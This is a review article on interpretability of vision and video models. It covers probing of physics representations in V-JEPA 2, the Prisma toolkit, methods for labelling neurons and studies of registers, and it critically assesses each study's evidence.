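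In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probes scored near chance (50%) in the early layers, then rose sharply to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The team named this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output, so a developer who uses only the final layer may be discarding useful information. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one, so the zone is not a feature of every video model.

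To find out which physical quantities were involved, the team simulated a ball rolling without friction, filmed from above for two-thirds of a second. They made 392 videos, combining eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and another 280 in which the ball accelerated. If vₓ and vᵧ are the ball's horizontal and vertical velocity in the image, its speed and direction are

r = √(vₓ² + vᵧ²) and θ = the angle of (vₓ, vᵧ).

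Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only at the emergence zone. They could read acceleration as early as velocity, which suggests that the model does not derive acceleration from velocity.

In the early layers, information about direction is scattered over many patches. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, it becomes readable from individual patches between layers 7 and 8. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half, so the model now represents direction independently of the ball's position.

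The zone also seems specific to tasks that depend on the order of events. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, but probes for counting objects or classifying photographs and everyday actions did not show the same jump.

### Shared machinery, separate representations

Direction of motion and physical plausibility become readable at the same depth. A physics simulator would reuse one set of variables for many purposes, but Joseph and colleagues concluded that the model does not reuse its representation of direction to judge plausibility, because the two representations are nearly perpendicular. They compared the subspaces for the two tasks, meaning the sets of directions in the model's activity that the probes rely on. From the emergence zone on, through most of the network, the average angle between these subspaces was 69–75°. For speed and plausibility it was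 80–83°.

The first conclusion is true but weaker than it seems, because two unrelated subspaces in a 1,024-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular by chance. A random subspace with k dimensions should capture a share k/1,024 of any other. The direction subspace should therefore overlap with plausibility by about 6–13%, and the team measured 7–13%. In the last four layers, the direction subspace grows to 400 dimensions and the overlap rises to 39%, which is also the amount expected by chance.

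So the two tasks share no more directions than expected by chance, but this doesn't rule out reuse. A model could use the direction of motion to compute whether an event is plausible and store the answer in an unrelated subspace, and the angles between the two subspaces would look the same.

The team found better evidence of a link by studying the attention heads. Some heads in the emergence zone attend unusually strongly to patches nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked this local attention in the zone and tested the model again. In the table, R² is the share of variation in direction that a probe explains, and a time step covers two video frames.

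| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

Moderate blocking impairs the physics tasks but hardly affects the classification of ImageNet photographs, though the heaviest blocking cuts ImageNet accuracy by two-thirds. Blocking also affects the two physics tasks differently. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility almost to chance but leaves direction mostly readable, while blocking three patches and one time step nearly destroys direction but leaves plausibility above chance. The tasks therefore probably depend on overlapping sets of heads rather than on one shared mechanism.

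### Is motion unlike language?

Joseph and colleagues found neurons tuned to particular directions of motion, which together cover the full circle. They compare this to the primate visual cortex, where many neurons jointly represent direction. To count the dimensions, they trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activity it used, and repeated the process with new probes until the probes failed. At the emergence zone, they found roughly 40–50 independent features for direction and about 20 for plausibility.

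They then tried to steer direction. They split the activity x into a part inside the direction subspace and a remainder, x = Vc + x⊥, where the columns of V span the subspace. They replaced the coordinates c with new ones, c\*, chosen so that all the probes would read a target angle:

x\* = Vc\* + x⊥

Steering along a single probe left an error of more than 80°, about the same as doing nothing, while steering along all of them reduced it to below 0.5°. The 0.5° figure probably overstates the method's precision, because the procedure picks c\* to satisfy the same probes it steers with. In a stricter test, the team read the result with a new probe trained on separate videos. The error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when they steered with 20 probes, and stayed above 50° with five or fewer. Controlling direction this way seems to take many dimensions, but the control is much less precise than half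 a degree.

Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, where one direction is often enough to control even a complex behaviour such as refusing a request. They write in the abstract of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that video takes "orders of magnitude more". The comparison is uneven because refusal is close to a yes-or-no trait, while direction of motion is circular and so needs at least two dimensions.

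Language models have circular features too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that several models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and presents evidence that they use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. These features would be a fairer comparison with a ball's direction.

A newer study partly restores the contrast. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the circle of weekdays in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B is continuous. When they moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Moving along the circle also had almost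 no effect on the hour the model predicted. They concluded that the circle behaves like seven separate states.

The ball videos can't establish that motion is continuous, because they contain only eight directions. It may well be, unlike weekdays, but the probes fitted a smooth curve through eight points, much as earlier researchers had drawn a ring through seven days. Joseph's team would need to test the angles in between, as Gupta and colleagues recommend for similar structures.

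The two kinds of steering also have different measures of success. Researchers check whether a steered language model refuses. Joseph and colleagues checked what a probe decoded from the altered activity, not whether a robot reached in a different direction or V-JEPA 2 predicted a different future. A quantity can become easier to decode without becoming more useful. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites a result by Wen and colleagues in which training a world model on the physical state of a scene made that state easier to decode but did not improve forecasts.

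The same problem affects a follow-up, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), which reports control of plausibility with a single direction in a smaller model, VideoMAE-base. Adding a probe's direction to the activity at layer 5 made that probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting it did the opposite. This is nearly guaranteed, since a large enough change along a probe's direction will change its output. Alam also reports that steering after layer 5 had no effect, but the probe was reading layer 5, which changes to later layers cannot affect. The probe's accuracy was only 70.1% at its best layer and 69.8% at the first, so this model shows no sharp emergence either. The result neither confirms nor refutes the contrast with language.

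### Beyond encoders and rolling balls

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers encoders trained on partly hidden videos, and models that generate video may work differently. The rolling balls may not resemble natural scenes, and the team did not trace a complete circuit. They also did not study contact or force, two of the three things that, in their safety argument, they say a robot might misjudge.

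Other researchers have started to fill these gaps. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) extends the probing to LTX-Video, a video diffusion model. In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) reports tracing the circuit that a video classifier uses to represent whether an action succeeded, even though the outcome may not affect the label it gives.

Joseph and colleagues suggest safety checks that run while a robot is operating. They propose using features from the middle layers, monitors that read many features at once, and the local attention heads at the emergence zone. These proposals follow fairly directly from the finding that physical information is strongest in the middle layers and spread over many dimensions. But the team has not built such checks or shown that they would prevent an accident.

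Better probes would still not reveal dangers that a robot's video encoder misses. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet blocking a robot's camera. If the robot's controller and its safety check both depend on that camera, the check may confirm the controller's mistake. A monitor inside the video encoder is even less independent, because it reads the same model's representation of the same image. It could help when the encoder detects a danger but the controller fails to act on it, but the robot would still need other sensors or physical limits for dangers the encoder misses.

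Interpretability research on robots has grown quickly, mostly on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered one such model in simulation and another on a physical robot arm, changing their behaviour without retraining. This is closer to the evidence the physics study lacks, because the outcome is a robot's behaviour. Members of the team have since founded a nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, to develop ways to interpret and control robot models. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), another group used interpretability to guide how they retrained a robot model, though they tested it on only one robot arm.

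Some of this research bears on Joseph's methods as well as the conclusions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies activation patching to two robot models. It cites a finding by Grant and colleagues that averaging activity over all positions destroys information a robot needs to act. Most probes in the physics study average this way, although the team also used probes that keep the patches separate.

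A robot model's fault may also lie outside its vision. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could decode the model's grounding, roughly its link between an instruction and the scene, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the fault arose later, in the part that produces actions. A monitor that read only the visual encoder would probably have missed it.

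## The tools, labelled data and community Joseph calls for

By 2024, a newcomer to language model interpretability could download a model, inspect its internals with TransformerLens and ask for help on a busy forum. Joseph argues that vision researchers lacked the shared software, released weights and community that made this possible. Good vision models were already free to download, so the missing weights were mainly those of sparse autoencoders, which every team had to train for itself.

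### Prisma as software

Ordinary machine learning code returns a model's final output and discards the intermediate results. Prisma names each intermediate result, such as the output of the attention heads in layer 11, and lets researchers attach a hook to it. A hook is a function that the program calls when the computation reaches that point. It can save the activity, which provides the data for probes and autoencoders. It can also return altered activity for the model to continue with, which is all that activation patching and steering require.

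Joseph took this design from TransformerLens, along with the logit lens, activation patching, displays of attention heads and a technique called direct logit attribution. The last of these works because the residual stream is a running sum. If x₀ is the input to the first layer and rₗ is what layer l adds, the score for category c is roughly

score(c) ≈ w · x₀ + Σₗ w · rₗ

where w holds the classifier's weights for that category. (The formula ignores a constant and treats the model's final rescaling step as fixed.) Each term is one layer's direct contribution to the answer. In Joseph's demonstration, the model began to separate tabby cat and collie from banana at the eighth layer.

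Prisma offers the same interface to more than 75 image and video transformers, so an experiment written for one needs few changes to run on another. It also includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders and code for training new ones. For practice, the team released nine tiny vision transformers with one to four layers. One uses large patches, which keep its attention grids small enough to read by eye.

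The project was active until at least mid-2025, but how well anyone has maintained it since is less clear. *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (Stevinson, 2025) describes adding support for more models, adding a better way to evaluate autoencoders, and using Prisma to study adversarial attacks. The team was still uploading autoencoders in spring 2025. Yet in April 2025 the *Vit-prisma* page on Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, still listed March 2024 as the date of the latest packaged release. Anyone who wanted the newer features probably had to install the development code.

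Other researchers have used Prisma's weights. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested a labelling method on its autoencoders in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, though two of them had also written papers with Joseph. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a more independent study, compared Prisma's autoencoders for four layers of CLIP with copies whose weights were random. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random copies was not always sharp. The comparison relied on looking at pictures for rarely active features, so it does not show that the whole set is poor. It does show the value of releasing weights, which allowed outside researchers to check them.

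Other groups have built tools for models that Prisma was not designed for. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL. *DreamReader* (2026) covers image generators, which Joseph had called the next frontier, but a harder one because they remove noise over many rounds. *DreamReader* describes Prisma as the vision counterpart to TransformerLens, which is used for language models, and describes vision toolkits in general as newer and less unified.

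### Finding words for what a model has learned

A researcher who has recorded a feature still has to say what it responds to. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities* discusses several ways to automate this. TextSpan, from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, takes advantage of the fact that CLIP puts pictures and phrases in the same space. To describe one attention head, it does the following:

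1. Run many images through CLIP and save the head's contribution cᵢ to the final representation of each image i.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to turn a long list of phrases into vectors.
3. Choose the phrase whose vector t captures the most variation between images, meaning the largest variance of cᵢ · t.
4. Remove the part of every cᵢ that lies along t, do the same to the remaining phrases, and return to step 3.

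The chosen phrases describe the head, so if most of them name colours, the head probably deals with colour. The method can only return phrases from its list, and it works best in late layers. Joseph cites evidence that a 12-layer model's internal directions start to line up with its output only around layer 9.

TextSpan also needs a text encoder that shares the vision model's space. DINOv2 has none because it learned from images alone, and an ordinary vision transformer has only its list of categories. Joseph's workaround is an adapter trained to turn DINO's vector for a photograph into CLIP's vector for the same photograph. Researchers can then compare the result with phrases, and the adapter's training images don't need captions. Joseph trained a four-layer adapter between two CLIP models and fed its output to an image generator, which produced a passable but less faithful copy of a portrait.

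Joseph warns that the adapter brings in all of CLIP's biases. It also fits awkwardly with the larger argument. If DINO is interesting because it may divide the world differently than people do, translating it into CLIP's terms will tend to hide the difference. Joseph would rather freeze the vision model and train a new text encoder to match it. Researchers could do this for several languages and compare the results, but they would still capture only what words can express.

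Captioning does not use the shared space. The researcher collects the images that most strongly activate a neuron, marks the regions where it is active, and uses a vision-language model to describe what those regions have in common. The researcher can then test the proposed concept by creating pictures of it with an image generator and checking whether the neuron responds.

When Joseph and Noah MacCallum tried captioning in 2024, it often failed at the first step. One neuron responded to tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, named the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. For another neuron, it kept naming frogs when the active regions were leaves, and hiding the frogs often left too little context. A reader gave the branch picture and the same prompt to Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which listed tree branches and foliage first. This was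 one try on one picture, but it suggested that better models would fix part of the problem.

By 2026 the scores were much higher. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a neuron. The method then generates five pictures of the label, measures the neuron's response and uses the result to propose a better label, for ten rounds. The main score is the probability that a neuron responds more strongly to a generated picture of its label than to a control image, so 0.5 is chance. LINE scored 0.94 on both a standard vision transformer and DINOv3, while the best older method scored 0.79 and 0.76 respectively. LINE needs no adapter for DINOv3 because it tests words by turning them into pictures.

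These scores favour LINE because it searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the neuron, and is then tested on generated pictures. The team also measured the correlation between each neuron's activity and how well its label fit the image, as scored by SigLIP, another model trained on images and text. The correlation was only about 0.03 for both transformers, and the older methods did no better. A low correlation is unsurprising for neurons that respond to few images, but the labels are still far from reliable descriptions.

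The mistake with the branches also still occurs. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but is labelled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. For each image that activates a neuron, they find a similar image that does not, then look for what only the activating images contain. This improved the labels. Joseph had suggested something similar in 2024, generating likely false positives and false negatives to test whether a label was too broad or too narrow.

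### The missing benchmark

Joseph concluded that the bottleneck was a lack of data labelled in fine detail. ImageNet's only label for a photograph of a man eating a burrito is "burrito", with nothing for the man, his shirt or the cutlery. Rob Graham, a Prisma contributor, used an automatic segmentation model to outline every object in ImageNet photographs. This helps with objects but not with concepts such as object permanence, which hardly anyone labels in videos. The later physics study avoided this problem by simulating its rolling balls, but nobody can simulate every concept a video model might learn.

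In late 2024 Joseph announced a "gold standard" dataset for vision transformers, to be made with the data-labelling company Pareto. It would show what individual neurons respond to, test automatic labels and compare neurons with autoencoder features. She promised pilot results soon, but by spring 2026 neither her publication list nor her forum profile showed any. The list stops at 2025, so the project may be delayed rather than abandoned.

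Meanwhile, others have published parts of what it was meant to provide. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a public benchmark, based on a large user study, for judging whether a unit responds to a single concept.

### Problems from the 2024 list

When Joseph launched Prisma, she published a long list of open problems, ranging from an afternoon's exploration to research projects. One was whether CLIP is easier to interpret than an ordinary vision transformer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of this question with human subjects. They showed people images that strongly activated an autoencoder feature, then asked them either to click where the feature would be active in a new image or to describe the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377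 people. In the table, a score of 50 is chance for locating features, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Learned from | Locating features | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer (ViT-B) | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
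| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The ordinary transformer did best, and models trained on captions did no better overall than models trained without text. This counts against Joseph's idea that learning from language makes a model readable, at least if the language is supposed to come from captions. It doesn't refute the idea, because category labels also reflect how people divide up the world. The comparison may also favour the ordinary transformer, since Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features worst and agreed on them least, so a benchmark built on human descriptions would also need to check those descriptions.

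In another problem on the list, Joseph asked what registers store and what breaks without them. Registers are extra blank positions in some vision transformers. In large models without them, a few patches of plain background develop very high activity and attract most of the attention, which registers prevent.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the odd patches in a version of CLIP to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the enormous activity to any patch, or to a blank position added to the finished model. In DINOv2, moving it to the blank position worked about as well as training the model with registers from the start. A probe could identify the ImageNet category from the added position with 84.5% accuracy, against 73.3% from a central patch, so the position holds information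 about the whole image. Switching the neurons off instead cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The study is close to the kind of mechanistic answer Joseph wanted, and its method is useful in practice because it doesn't require retraining the model.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on registers, another suggestion on the list. They report that registers hold high-level concepts, while high-norm patches hold texture and background. Removing the five most active register features made the model's output 48% less similar to the original, compared with 0.3% for the high-norm patches.

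The evidence for this division of labour is weak. Removing the five least active register features did nearly as much damage, 47%, so the content of the features hardly mattered. A vision-language model labelled the features by describing their patches, and patches from plain backgrounds will look like texture whatever information the model has stored there. Jiang and colleagues' probes could predict an image's category from such patches almost as well as from the CLS token. Varma and colleagues also used the smallest DINOv2, whereas earlier researchers had found the problem in the largest ones. In a simpler and more informative experiment, replacing one of the four registers with its average activity changed almost nothing, but replacing a second cut the similarity by about half.

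### Building a community

Joseph intended the 2024 *Bridging* post as an "adapter" between two groups of researchers. Sparse autoencoder research had developed largely on the alignment forums. FAIR had long done interpretability work, but most people there did not know mechanistic interpretability. Joseph's choice of employer had led to lively debates with others at MATS. Her role as leader of Meta's interpretability community suggests that the two groups have stayed connected. The physics study is better evidence, since it examines Meta's own video models for AI safety reasons.

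The workshop at the 2025 computer vision conference CVPR brought the subject to a wider audience. The organisers wrote in their proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. They thought the interpretability community was smaller in vision than in language because language research has traditionally had closer ties to safety. Neel Nanda contributed money for extras such as dinners because he thought workshops were a good way to start collaborations. Joseph opened the programme with a 50-minute tutorial on Prisma. The circle was still small, as three of the organisers had written papers with her.

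Its 2026 successor, the How Do Vision Models Work workshop, widened the subject from mechanisms to how vision models learn, represent and reason. That should attract more people, though fewer of them may study networks' internal mechanisms.

Prisma's early roadmap described the sign of success as a "renaissance" of papers, software and niche communities. Something like it has begun, and much of the newer work, including the register studies and the tools for image generators, comes from teams that do not include Joseph. The gap in software has narrowed most. Labels remain further behind, because researchers with a better toolkit can record thousands of features in an afternoon and still be unsure what to call them.
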